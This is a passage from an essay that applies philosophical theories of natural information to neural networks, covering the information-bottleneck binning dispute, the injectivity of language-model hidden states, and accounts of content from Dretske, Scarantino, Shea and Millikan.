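They needed bins because the exact calculation gives the same useless answer for every layer at every stage of training. If each pattern gives a layer its own activation vector, the vector identifies the pattern. No equivocation is left, so the mutual information is the whole entropy of the source, log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Even two units can give every pattern its own vector, since real numbers can differ in any decimal place. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow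 in Deep Neural Networks* that this happens for almost all possible weights if the units apply a function like tanh, which never gives two different inputs the same output.

If the inputs are continuous, the mutual information is infinite. An exact real number has endless binary digits, and each digit can add information. A function that replaces every negative number with zero discards some information, and *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that a network using this function can have finite mutual information. But a layer that passes on even a small range of a continuous input unchanged still has infinite information about it.

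Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, used a single unit to show how binning can produce apparent compression. They drew the input from a normal distribution, multiplied it by a weight, applied tanh and sorted the result into 30 bins. The exact information between input and output is infinite for any nonzero weight, but the binned information depends on the weight. When the weight is small, all the outputs lie near zero and fall into few bins. As it grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the binned information rises. When it is very large, nearly all the outputs are close to −1 or 1, so they fall into two bins and the binned information drops to about one bit.

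When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the binned information only rose. They then repeated the original experiment with ReLU and 100 bins, and found no compression in the ReLU layers. Some networks that did not compress still did well on new data. They called the choice of bins somewhat arbitrary because binning is not part of the network's operation.

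Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the dispute in *Information Bottleneck*. While the paper by Saxe and colleagues was under review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" (ICLR is a machine-learning conference). They wrote that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and gave an example in which a network without tanh did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and again found no compression phase. Lorenzen and colleagues also list later studies, of which some found compression, some did not, and many had mixed results.

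The true value could not have changed, and Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned figures had been tracking clustering instead. As training proceeds, inputs of the same class produce activation vectors that lie closer together, so more of them share a bin. The fall in the binned figures therefore reflected a real change in the network, but not a loss of information.

To obtain a mutual information that does vary, they built networks that add random noise to the output of every hidden unit. A little noise barely affected accuracy. A network that recognises handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1, and about 2,200 with a level of 0.5. The noise makes nearby activation vectors hard to tell apart, so clustering reduces the mutual information.

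Lorenzen and colleagues instead trained networks whose activations could take only a few values. The bins were then part of the computation, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly. They found compression in the last hidden layer of networks that used tanh, but in no hidden layer of those that used ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Larger networks lost no information even at low precision. The researchers concluded that the original result was not an artefact of binning, but that its critics were right that compression does not always occur.

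Shwartz-Ziv later accepted part of the criticism. His 2023 review with Yann LeCun, *To Compress or Not to Compress*, states that the mutual information between input and representation is infinite in a deterministic network, and that binned results depend on bin size.

Our table for the language unit also uses bins, but only two, one for activations above zero and one for the rest. If we recorded the exact activation, most of the 10,000 firings would probably have a unique value. Given one of those values, the probability of French in our sample would be either 0 or 1. So the figure of 0.9 depends on which activations we count as the same signal, as well as on the source. Zero is a less arbitrary boundary than the edges of 30 equal bins, because in many networks a unit at zero contributes nothing to the next layer. But the strength of a firing unit's effect on the next layer depends on its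 exact activation, which the two-bin table leaves out.

### Hidden states that identify the prompt

Large language models have the same problem with their whole activation vectors, because different prompts almost surely give different hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues prove this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, even for the vector at the last token alone. The theorem assumes random starting weights, a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, smooth functions throughout and a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps in training.

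The proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. Because the network's functions are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero. Training doesn't change this, because a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with none. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them together.

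Exceptions are easy to build by hand. If two tokens have exactly the same starting vector, replacing one with the other doesn't change the network's activations. Rounding can also make vectors coincide, so Nikolaou and colleagues tested real models. They ran 100,000 prompts through six models, compared about 5 billion pairs of vectors, and found none less than a millionth apart, their threshold for counting two vectors as identical. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold. They also added each token in the vocabulary in turn to the ten prompts with the closest vectors. This gave, by their count, more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none were identical.

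Storing the weights at lower precision also produced no collisions, but rounding the activations can produce them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions with 8-bit activations and a modest number, mostly in deeper layers, with 4-bit activations. Four bits allow only 16 values, about half the 30 bins in the 2017 experiment.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens in the first position until one produces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in an average of 28 seconds. The algorithm needs the vectors at all positions in a layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from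 it to future work.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only if we restrict the inputs to actual sequences of tokens, because many of their components can give the same output for different inputs. Invertibility on these sequences is enough for a theory of information, since only they belong to the source.

For graded theories, this means that the mutual information between the prompt and the exact final vector equals the entropy of the prompt, whatever the weights are. The theorem also covers untrained models. If the text settles which language its last token is in, an untrained model's final vector has all 0.161 bits of information about the language of a token in our original sample, more than twice the 0.071 bits that the trained language unit has. Nobody would conclude from this that the untrained model recognises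 French. Training changes how the information is arranged and how easily a limited decoder can extract it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) identifies this arrangement as the open question, in particular how the recoverable information relates to the directions the model uses to make its predictions.

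## Nested information, digital form and the most specific content of a signal

An ordinary signal carries many pieces of information at once, as does a hidden state that determines the whole prompt. Dretske points out that a signal carrying the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is a parallelogram and that it is not a circle. Saying what an activation is about therefore requires choosing one of the many pieces of information it carries, and Dretske's proposal for signals was to choose the most specific.

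### What comes along with what

The information that t is G is nested in s's being F if s's being F carries the information that t is G. Sometimes the connection is a matter of logic, as when a figure's being a square carries the information that it is a rectangle. Sometimes it depends on laws and working equipment, as when a doorbell's ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button. Nesting need not run both ways, since a rectangle need not be a square.

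This makes information different from the meaning of a sentence. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, his sentence means only that he won't come. But his saying it may also carry the information that he dislikes the host, or that he speaks English.

"The token is in a Romance language" and "the token is not Japanese" are both nested in the language unit's "French or Catalan". All three have a probability of one given that the unit fires, so requiring a probability of one gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others as a label.

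### Digital and analog form

In *Sensation and Perception*, an extract from his book, Dretske (1981) says that a signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no other information about s, except what is already nested in s's being F. If the signal also carries more specific information about s, it carries the information that s is F in analog form. Engineers usually draw the distinction differently, calling a representation analog if it varies continuously, like the height of mercury in a thermometer, and digital if it has separate states, like a warning light.

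If somebody says, "The cup has coffee in it," the listener learns nothing else about the cup, so the statement carries this information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries the same information, but only along with the cup's shape and colour and roughly how full it is, so the photograph carries it in analog form. The photograph also has digital content, which is everything it carries about the scene taken together, but only an enormously complex sentence could express it.

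A signal can have a different digital content for each object it bears on. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, imagines a cry of dismay as a bridge collapses. The cry might carry in digital form both the information that the bridge has collapsed and the information that a car has plunged into the river. For his account of belief, Dretske wanted a single content, which he called semantic content. A fact is the semantic content of a signal if the signal carries it and it is not nested in any other information the signal carries. If the bridge could have collapsed without the car falling, but the car could not have fallen unless the bridge collapsed, then the collapse is nested in the fall and cannot be the semantic content.

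### The speedometer and the four tones

Dretske's main example is a device for teaching people to change gear. A car can travel at any whole number of miles per hour from 0 to 99, with all 100 speeds equally likely. A speedometer registers the speed exactly, so it carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. It feeds a converter that sounds one of four tones, depending on which gear the driver should be in.

The third tone sounds at speeds from 25 to 49, which are 25 of the 100 possibilities, so it carries log₂ (100/25) = 2 bits. The same calculation gives the information carried by each of the other tones.

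| Tone | Speeds (mph) | Probability | Information carried | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–14 | 0.15 | 2.74 bits | 3.91 bits |
| Second | 15–24 | 0.10 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Third | 25–49 | 0.25 | 2.00 bits | 4.64 bits |
| Fourth | 50–99 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 5.64 bits |
| Weighted average | | | 1.74 bits | 4.90 bits |

On average, the tones carry about a quarter as much information as the speedometer. Dividing the speeds into four ranges of 25 would transmit slightly more, 2 bits, because the four tones would be equally common, but those ranges would not match the gears. The tones are useful because of this match, which the number of bits does not measure.

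At 43 mph, the speedometer carries the information that the car is travelling at between 25 and 49 mph, but in analog form, because it also carries the exact speed. The third tone carries it in digital form. At 32 mph, the needle is in a different position but the tone is the same. Dretske thinks that classification consists in this loss of information, because a system treats different things as the same only when it has discarded some of the differences between them.

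He contrasts this with a program that recognises a letter by matching it exactly against a stored template. The program's label applies to only one A, in one typeface, size and orientation. The label therefore carries all the information in the picture, and the program has only changed the physical form of that information. To recognise the letter A in general, a program must give the same response to many different pictures, so nobody could tell from the response which picture it was given.

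Chater generalises the point to any deterministic computation. A cash register gives 8 for 3 + 5, 4 + 4 and 6 + 2, so it sorts additions into classes by their answers. We can infer the class from the output, but not the particular addition. A system without symbols can do this too. A string laid along a river on a map and then pulled straight preserves the river's length on the map but not its bends.

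The argument is sound for the output as a whole, because if no two inputs produce the same output, the output has not grouped any of them together. But a system can classify in one place and keep all the details in another, just as a driver can listen to the tone while watching the needle.

### A hidden state as a photograph of the prompt

Because different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, an exact hidden state carries the information that the prompt is one particular string of tokens. No information about the wording could be more specific, so by Dretske's definition this is the only information about the prompt that the state carries in digital form.

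The information that the prompt is in French is nested in the prompt's exact wording, so the hidden state carries it in analog form. The same is true of the information that the prompt asks a question, and of every other feature a researcher might look for. It is also true at every layer, and in untrained models, because those hidden states identify the prompt too. However much computation produced a trained model's last hidden state, that state groups no two prompts together, so on this definition it is in the same position as the label from the template-matching program.

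Dretske used the distinction to separate seeing from believing. Someone who glances at a playground may see 27 children without believing that there are 27. Dretske held that the experience carries the number in analog form, and that the person extracts only something less specific, such as that there are more than a dozen. He supported this with experiments in which George Sperling and others showed people nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds. The viewers could identify only three or four, but a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone affected which ones they identified. Information about more than three or four letters must therefore have lasted until the marker appeared.

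A language model that reads a passage followed by a question is in a similar position. In a decoder-only model, the activations for the passage cannot depend on the question, because it comes later. They have to carry enough information to answer many possible questions, and the question then affects which of that information the model extracts.

A system may never extract some of the information it carries. Dretske discusses monkeys that had learned to choose the larger of two rectangles but found it extremely difficult to choose the middle one of three. If a monkey's experience carries the information that A is larger than B and B is larger than C, it also carries the information that B is in the middle, even though the monkey cannot use that information to choose B. Likewise, a hidden state carries the number of letters in the third word even if no later step in the model uses it.

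### Where a network discards information

A threshold is the closest thing in a network to the four tones. Dividing activations into firing and not firing merges all those above zero, much as the third tone merges 25 speeds, but the next layer usually receives the exact activation. A unit that turns negative sums into zero does merge inputs when it does not fire. All 990,000 tokens on which the language unit does not fire would give the next layer the same number, whereas the tokens on which it fires could give different numbers.

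A linear probe discards more information, because it reduces a whole activation vector to a yes or no, but that conversion happens in the probe, not in the network.

Class labels are a clearer case. Images given to a network that recognises handwritten digits may differ in hundreds of details, but the network outputs one of only ten labels, which carry at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits on average. Chater gave an early example with the same structure, a competitive network in which units inhibit one another until only one remains active. In the simplest case, with equal connections, the winner is the unit that was most active at the start, and all other information about the starting values is lost.

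Something similar happens when the program running a language model picks the most probable next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the chosen token carries at most 15.6 bits. A prompt of twenty tokens carries 312 bits if every string is equally likely, so at least 296 bits are lost at this step. But the full list of 50,000 probabilities from which the program chooses may still distinguish many prompts, because it is a long list of exact numbers.

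If the program instead picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, the token carries no probability-one information about the prompt. The usual formula gives every token a probability above zero, so any token could follow any prompt, and the chosen token rules out no prompt. If the program chooses only among the few most probable tokens, the chosen token rules out every prompt that would have put it outside that group.

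Invariances also discard information, but only if they are exact. An image network that takes the largest activation over a patch of an image gives the same result wherever in the patch that activation occurs, so the location is lost. The clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues found does not convert information to digital form by Dretske's definition, because the activation vectors in a cluster are not identical. It does make the conversion easy for a later step that has a threshold or some noise.

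A whole late layer therefore does not convert information from analog to digital form, so long as each prompt keeps its own vector, but part of the layer can. Chater describes a sheet of paper with the sum 6 + 3 + 2 on it, to which somebody adds the answer, 11. The paper carries the same information as before, because the sum already determined the answer and is still there. But the "11" on its own carries the answer without the sum. Similarly, in a layer with a clean French unit among thousands of others, that unit could carry the information that the token is French in digital form while the layer as a whole carries it in analog form. So it makes little sense to ask at which layer a network converts a feature to digital form without saying which part of the layer is meant.

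Finding such a part would not show that the network recognises anything, either. Dretske says in a note that the device with the tones neither sees nor knows how fast the car is going. On his account, conversion to digital form is necessary but not sufficient for belief. The other conditions concern how a structure acquires its role during learning.

### Properties that no signal can separate

Dretske accepts that any signal carrying the information that a liquid is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, because water cannot exist without them. This is a problem for a theory of thought, since a child can believe that something is water without believing anything about oxygen.

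The definition of digital form helps to identify "water" as the content, because "water" is more specific than "contains oxygen". Dretske also suggests testing the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child does not respond to them as water, the child has not become sensitive to the oxygen, even though every sample in the lessons contained it. A researcher can test a network in the same way. If a unit fires on French recipes, the researcher can try French text that contains no recipes and recipes in other languages.

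The test fails when neither property can occur without the other. Each token in a language model's vocabulary has a number, so a token might be the word "chien" if and only if it is number 21,407. A unit that fires on exactly this token carries both pieces of information in digital form. Dretske's definition gives no reason to say that the unit is about the word rather than the number.

### Contents without a name

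Within the table's three language categories, the most specific information that a firing of the language unit carries is "French or Catalan". But the network is deterministic, and the unit fires on 10,000 particular tokens in their contexts, so a firing also carries the information that the token is one of those 10,000. If all million tokens are equally likely, this is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, compared with log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits for "French or Catalan". The unit fires on exactly half of the French and Catalan tokens, and the extra bit is the information that the token is in that half.

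Strictly, then, the firing carries even the information "French or Catalan" in analog form. Its digital content is a disjunction of 10,000 texts, for which no language has a word. Dretske could accept this, since he allowed that a picture's digital content could be just as hard to express. But it makes the most specific content a poor source of labels for units.

Chater concludes more broadly that whether a signal carries a piece of information in digital form depends on how we describe the signal and the source. In one example, a truthful poisoner is asked whether a cup has coffee in it and says yes, in a faltering voice that he has only when he has poisoned the cup. If we distinguish only "yes" from "no" and coffee from no coffee, the answer carries in digital form the information that there is coffee. If we also distinguish the tone of voice and the poison, the same answer carries that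 information in analog form, because it also carries the more specific information that there is poisoned coffee.

The choice of description can make a detector's work seem unnecessary. Chater imagines an eye with 100,000 points, each active or not, connected to a ferret detector. We could describe the eye as having two states, one for all the patterns that set off the detector and one for all the rest. The eye would then carry in digital form the information that there is a ferret whenever the detector does. We could likewise sort a language model's prompts, before the model processes them, into those that will make the language unit fire and those that will not.

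Dretske called the speedometer analog relative to what the system was designed to communicate. We can't choose a description of the language unit this way, because nobody designed it to communicate anything in particular. Chater compares choosing a description to counting, which is useful even though the number of things in a cupboard depends on whether a bottle and its cap count as one thing or two. He also notes that no description of the eye, however odd, would let it produce the right behaviour without a brain. This suggests that it is reasonable, for networks, to merge two activations only if later steps treat them alike. By that standard, the two-state description of prompts is a bad one, because the first layer responds to every difference between tokens.

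### Near causes and far causes

A listener's experience of a doorbell carries information about the bell, the button and the eardrum, yet we say that the listener hears the bell. The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes Dretske asking why the bell should be special if the experience also carries information about the eardrum.

The definition of semantic content makes this question harder to answer, because it favours whatever is nearest to the signal. If the eardrum vibrates in a certain way only when the bell rings, the information that the bell is ringing is nested in the information that the eardrum is vibrating that way. Chater argues that everything a signal carries is nested in information about the signal's own state, so the definition, taken literally, rules out any fact about the source as the signal's semantic content.

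The definition still fails after the signal's own state is excluded. Chater imagines two playing cards leaning against each other, so that neither can stay up without the other, and an observer who calls out whether the left card is up. "The left card is up" and "the right card is up" are each nested in the other, so neither can be the semantic content. He proposes accepting both in such ties. The call then has two contents, one of them about a card the observer did not mention.

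Dretske held that when we hear a doorbell, the experience gives the bell a primary representation and the button only a secondary one. If a wiring fault began to set off the bell, the experience would still carry the information that the bell was ringing, but no longer that somebody was pressing the button, because only the information about the button depends on the link between button and bell.

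Perceptual constancy, which Dretske also discusses, can be used to rule out causes nearer than the perceived object as the content of an experience. A ring seen from different angles projects different ellipses onto the retina but still looks circular, so the experience does not carry the information that the retinal image has any particular shape. Likewise, if many different vibrations of the eardrum produce the same experience of a bell, none of them is the content of that experience.

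This rules out each particular near cause as the content, but not the disjunction of them all. Chater's ferret detector carries the information that the eye is in one of the patterns that set it off, and the experience of the bell carries the information that the eardrum is vibrating in one of the relevant ways. If normal hearing counts as a channel condition, the bell rings if and only if the eardrum is vibrating in one of these ways, so the two facts rank equally under Chater's repaired definition.

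In a network, every unit after the first layer has such a chain behind it. The layer 20 unit from the earlier example fires only when a French-or-Catalan unit in layer 10 does. "The token is French or Catalan" is nested in "the layer 10 unit is firing", so the more specific content of the layer 20 unit is a fact about another part of the network. If any of several layer 10 units can set it off, its firing carries the information that at least one of them is firing, but not that any particular one is. At the other end of the chain, its firing might also carry the information that whoever wrote the text knows French or Catalan. Machine translation would break that link, as a wiring fault breaks the link between bell and button, but the unit would still carry the information about the text's language.

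## Information as a change in probability

Nine in ten of the language unit's firings are on French tokens, but Dretske's definition requires certainty, so a firing never carries the information that the token is French. Someone who saw the unit fire would still learn a good deal about whether the token was French. Several later theories therefore replace certainty with a change in probability.

### Information about and information that

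Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information without Truth*, give a simple version. A signal s being F carries natural information about an object o being G only if

P(o is G, given s is F) > P(o is G, given s is not F).

They state this as a necessary condition, but Stegmann points out that they clearly mean it to be sufficient as well. Smoke machines produce smoke without fire, and mumps sometimes causes spots. Spots still carry information about measles, because patients with spots are more likely to have measles than patients without them.

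A firing of the language unit meets the condition for both French and Catalan. The probability of French is 0.9 when the unit fires and about 0.001 when it doesn't, and the probability of Catalan is 0.1 when it fires and 0.009 when it doesn't.

Scarantino and Piccinini separate information *about* something from information *that* something is so. A ringing doorbell carries the information that a visitor is at the door only if there is one. But if children rang the bell and ran away, the ring still carries information about a visitor's being there, because it makes a visitor more likely. Dretske had accepted part of this, writing that information about a thing comes in degrees while information that it has a particular property does not. They disagree over which kind a theory should concentrate on because Dretske wanted to explain knowledge, while Scarantino and Piccinini want to explain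 behaviour, and animals often act on signals that make something likely but not certain, as when they run from sounds that usually come from predators.

The condition compares two probabilities, so a high probability given the signal isn't enough for the signal to carry information. Suppose a unit fired at random on one token in a hundred. About 98 per cent of the tokens it fired on would be neither French nor Catalan, but the same would be true of the tokens it didn't fire on. A firing would therefore carry no information about language. Stegmann calls the share of firings that go with a property the degree of coincidence, and he cites experiments by Robert Rescorla in which rats' learning depended on more than this share. Rescorla played rats a tone and gave them electric shocks. When a shock came with 40 per cent of the tones and never without one, the rats learned the association as strongly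 as they could. At 20 per cent they learned it nearly as well. When the probability of a shock was 20 per cent with or without the tone, they hardly learned it at all, although the degree of coincidence was the same as in the second case.

### Measuring a single signal

Scarantino developed the theory further in 2015. He thinks that Dretske's definition runs together two relations that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had distinguished in 1950, when he was studying how evidence supports a hypothesis. Evidence may make a hypothesis highly probable, or it may make it more probable than it was. Scarantino therefore gives two definitions, in which d stands for background data, a set of propositions that somebody may or may not know:

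- r's being G carries incremental information about s's being F if and only if P(s is F, given r is G and d) ≠ P(s is F, given d);
- the degree of overall support that r's being G provides for s's being F is P(s is F, given r is G and d).

Incremental information is positive if the probability rises and negative if it falls. Dretske required both positive incremental information and an overall support of exactly one.

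The change in probability and the resulting probability can favor different languages. In the Catalan newspaper's archive, which has a hundred Catalan tokens for every French one, a firing raises the probability of French from 0.010 to 0.083 and lowers the probability of Catalan from 0.990 to 0.917. The firing is evidence against Catalan, even though the token is still very probably Catalan.

Scarantino also corrects Dretske's arithmetic. Dretske needed a measure for individual signals, because Shannon's mutual information is an average, and he proposed

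surprisal of the state − equivocation of the signal.

The equivocation here is the uncertainty that remains after one particular signal. It is still an average over all the states the source might be in, so it is the same whichever state we ask about. When the language unit fires, the probability of French is 0.9 and that of Catalan is 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. French and Catalan each make up one token in a hundred, so each has a surprisal of 6.64 bits. Dretske's measure subtracts the remaining uncertainty from the surprisal, which gives 6.17 bits for both languages, even though French is nine times as probable as Catalan after the firing.

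Scarantino replaces it with a measure that Robert Fano published in 1961:

log₂ [ P(state given signal and d) / P(state given d) ].

This is pointwise mutual information with the background data made explicit. Some Bayesian philosophers had already used it to measure how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. The values below use the table of a million tokens as background data.

| Language | Before | After a firing | Change | After a silence | Change |
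|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.01 | 0.90 | +6.49 bits | 0.001 | −3.31 bits |
| Catalan | 0.01 | 0.10 | +3.32 bits | 0.009 | −0.14 bits |
| Other | 0.98 | 0 | minus infinity | 0.990 | +0.01 bits |

The probability of "other" falls to zero when the unit fires. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the measure gives minus infinity for this change, as it does whenever a signal rules something out. Dretske's measure gives −0.44 bits for the same change.

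Scarantino takes the content of a signal to be everything in such a table: which states changed in probability, by how much, and how probable they are now. Brian Skyrms, who developed his account from models of signalling, had included only the changes. Scarantino objects that the recipient of a signal also wants to know what the world is probably like. The final probabilities are not enough on their own either, because a stuck petrol gauge leaves us with a probability for every level of petrol but changes none of them.

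Scarantino accepts that information is relative to background data and therefore depends on minds. He thinks it can still be objective, as a car's speed is objective relative to an observer. His probabilities are the degrees of belief that are rational given the signal and the data, so if two people with the same data disagree, at least one of them is wrong. This avoids a problem with frequencies, because a single event can have a probability even if nothing like it has happened before. But it also means that a firing carries a definite amount of information only relative to a particular set of background data.

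### Correlations that hold for a reason

The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined that all the coins in his pocket happened to be silver. Someone who knows this and is told that a certain coin is in the pocket can conclude that it is silver. Scarantino thinks the message carries information about the metal, even though the correlation is an accident. It would be unwise to rely on the correlation tomorrow, because a copper coin put in the pocket would not turn into silver, but Scarantino regards reliability as a separate matter.

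Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, begins with an equally undemanding definition. An item a's being F carries correlational information about b's being G if and only if P(b is G, given a is F) ≠ P(b is G). He calls this information *exploitable* if there are regions D and D′ such that, whenever a is in D and b is in D′, a's being F changes the probability that b is G, always in the same direction and for the same reason. A region can be a stretch of space and time or any other collection, such as a species.

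Shea explains the need for a single reason with an example about food. Suppose a particular shade of green on meat is a sign of a harmful bacterium, and the same shade on leaves happens to be a sign of a plant toxin. A person who fell ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by luck, because whatever connects the colour with illness in meat has nothing to do with leaves. Where there is a single reason, we can extend what we have learned to new cases. Someone who has compared the rings and ages of a few trees can work out that a tree with 42 rings is 42 years old, even if none of those trees had 42 rings.

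In the sample where all the French and Catalan text came from newspapers, a firing of the language unit makes it certain that the text is from a newspaper. Scarantino's theory counts this as information about newspapers, relative to data about that sample. On Shea's definition the correlation is not exploitable, because the unit is connected with newspapers only by how somebody collected the text. The correlation with French is exploitable if the same property of French text makes the unit fire throughout a region. If the unit fired on French recipes because of the ingredients and on French poems because of the accents, there would be two exploitable correlations, one for recipes and one for poems.

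Ruth Millikan had a similar idea before Shea. On her account of locally recurring signs, from the early 2000s, a sign belongs to a type that correlates with what it signifies within some limited domain, and there must be a reason in nature why the correlation persists. She also required the correlation to be strong enough to have influenced how organisms use the sign, through evolution or learning. Stegmann notes that this makes information depend on a user with a history. Under her requirement, a correlation carries no information until an organism has exploited it.

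If training counts as learning, Millikan's condition has the attractive consequence that the hidden states of an untrained model would not be signs of anything. The exact hidden states identify the prompt, so they correlate with everything about its wording, but those correlations have not yet changed any of the model's weights. In a trained model, the language unit's firing would be a sign of French only if its correlation with French had shaped how later layers respond to the unit.

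Millikan later proposed that we calculate a correlation over the cases that the animal or species has actually sampled. This answered a problem she had raised about bacteria that swim along the Earth's magnetic field to find water with little oxygen. Such water lies toward magnetic north in the northern hemisphere and toward magnetic south in the southern hemisphere, so how well a bacterium's internal compass correlates with oxygen depends on whether we count the bacteria of one hemisphere or of the whole ocean. For a network, the sampled cases would be its training text. Scarantino welcomes the proposal but regards it as an instance of his own view in which the background data are data about past samples.

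### Too much information

Shea calls his definition of exploitable information "extremely liberal", and the basic idea is liberal too. When the language unit fires, that raises the probability that the token is French, that it is Catalan, that it is in a Romance language, that there is an accented letter nearby, that the author has been to Paris, and that a reader will want a translation. The firing carries correlational information about all of these, and most of that information is probably exploitable too.

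If the probabilities are plain frequencies, it is difficult for a signal not to carry information about a property. The unit fires on 10,000 tokens in a million. A firing leaves the probability of a property unchanged only if the property is exactly as common among those 10,000 tokens as among the million, which is possible only if the number of tokens that have it is a multiple of 100. A property of 500,050 tokens, for example, would have to belong to 5,000.5 of the 10,000. So a firing will almost always carry a tiny amount of information even about whether a token is at an odd or even place in the sample. Shea can exclude this information because there is no reason for the difference in frequency. Scarantino can exclude it only if rational degrees of belief ignore such differences.

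Information of this sort also fails to nest. "Not French" is nested in "Catalan", because a Catalan token is never French. But when the language unit fires, the probability of "Catalan" rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and the probability of "not French" falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The firing therefore carries positive information about "Catalan" and negative information about "not French", even though "not French" follows from "Catalan".

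Shea keeps all of these correlations and then chooses among them by their role in explaining how the system performs its task, which is one of several rules for picking a single content. His warning against looking for determinacy in the wrong place seems fair, because correlation is supposed to be the starting point for a theory of content and doesn't have to settle the content by itself. But because correlations are so plentiful, finding one between a unit and a property is only weak evidence that the unit is about that property.

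### Information about what is false

On the 1,000 Catalan tokens where the unit fires, its firing carries 6.49 bits of positive information about French, the same amount as on French tokens. Millikan and Kraemer object to results like this. If natural information can be false, the possibility of falsehood no longer distinguishes thoughts and sentences from natural signs.

Stegmann spells out a reply based on Scarantino and Piccinini's distinction. The firing carries the information that the token has a 0.9 probability of being French, which is true even when the token turns out to be Catalan. It never carries the information that the token is French. Scarantino prefers the phrase "information about" for the same reason. If a signal raises the probability of a disease from 0.01 to 0.02, an earlier definition of Shea's lets one say that the signal carries the information that the patient has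 the disease, which would be very misleading.

Kraemer's objection to including probabilities in a signal's content applies to this reply. If we replace "s is F" in Dretske's definition with "French has a probability of 0.9", the firing must make it certain that the probability is 0.9, when this was less than certain before. But if the 0.9 is the share of French among the firings in our table, it was 0.9 all along, and we have no wider collection of tables over which it might have varied. Kraemer therefore assigns probabilistic contents to sequences of signs rather than to single signs. Someone who observed many firings along with the languages of the tokens could learn the approximate share of French, which a single firing doesn't have. His view keeps natural information true, but it does little to explain what a network does with a short prompt, where the unit may fire only once.

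Scarantino avoids the objection because he does not use Dretske's definition for these contents. On his theory, a signal carries information by changing a probability, and it does not have to make any fact certain. The probabilities are relative to data, so his theory makes information depend on minds, which Dretske wanted to avoid.

He also argues that insisting on truth gives bad results. Suppose that fever raises the probability of measles from 0.1 to 0.99 and of flu from 0.1 to 0.1001, and lowers the probability of dengue from 0.1 to 0.0001. Millikan's 2013 theory requires only that the pattern is not accidental and that the disease is present. If the patient has dengue, the fever is therefore a sign of dengue, although it makes dengue a thousand times less likely. Requiring the probability to rise would exclude this case, but in a patient with flu, the fever would still be a sign of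 flu and not of measles, even though nobody could learn from the fever that the patient has flu.

The repaired theory would likewise make a firing on a Catalan token a sign of Catalan and not of French. Anyone who saw only the firing would guess French, and a later layer trained on the unit's usual behaviour would process the token as French. This is a good argument for Scarantino if we want information to explain what recipients do. It has less force against someone who wants information to explain knowledge, since a recipient who saw only the firing would not know what language the token was in.

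### What scientists mean by information

Stegmann accepts that changes in probability matter to animals. These changes explain how animals come to respond to signals, as Rescorla's experiments show, and they give some support to the predictions that animals make. But he doubts that they are what biologists and psychologists mean by "information".

One of Stegmann's examples is the alarm call that vervet monkeys give when an eagle approaches. The call raises the probability of an eagle, but also of a feathered animal, of something with two eyes, and of other monkeys running into the bushes. Researchers say only that the call carries the information that an eagle, or some predator in the air, is approaching. Stegmann thinks they choose this content because they believe the call brings it to mind in the monkeys that hear it. If so, the information lies in the effect on the receiver, and the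 change in probability only partly explains that effect.

His other example is learning from one experience. A rat that falls ill after eating a food once may avoid it from then on, and researchers describe such animals as having acquired information, even though one coincidence is not a correlation. In a 1964 experiment, the experimenters made the rats sick with X-rays, so no physical tendency of the food to cause illness could account for the information.

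Scarantino has a partial answer to each example. He allows that scientists sometimes use "information" for what a signal represents, which is more than a change in probability, although he believes that representation depends on such a change. This concedes much of what Stegmann claims about the vervets. The rat is easier for him to explain. Millikan had argued that the fizzing of a particular bomb carries information about its explosion even though the two are not correlated, since neither is part of a repeated sequence. Scarantino replied that they are correlated even if they happen only once, because hearing the fizz makes it rational to expect an explosion more strongly. It may similarly be rational to suspect a food after one bad meal, even if the suspicion is wrong. But Stegmann asks how degrees of belief can belong in a theory meant to explain information without minds.

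Much as in the vervet example, a researcher who labels a unit "French" has chosen one property out of the many that its firing makes more likely. Stegmann's account of the vervets suggests looking at how the unit's firing affects its receivers, which in a network are the later layers.

### A theory without probabilities

In 2006, Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed a different solution, a definition that mentions neither beliefs nor the troublesome probabilities of causes given their effects. As Scarantino and Piccinini report it, s's being F carries information about o's being G if and only if it is non-vacuously true that, if o were not G, s would not have been F. For example, smoke carries information about a fire if there would have been no smoke without the fire. "Non-vacuously" excludes cases where o could not have failed to be G, because the conditional would then be true for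 every signal. Both events must actually occur, so information on this definition is always true.

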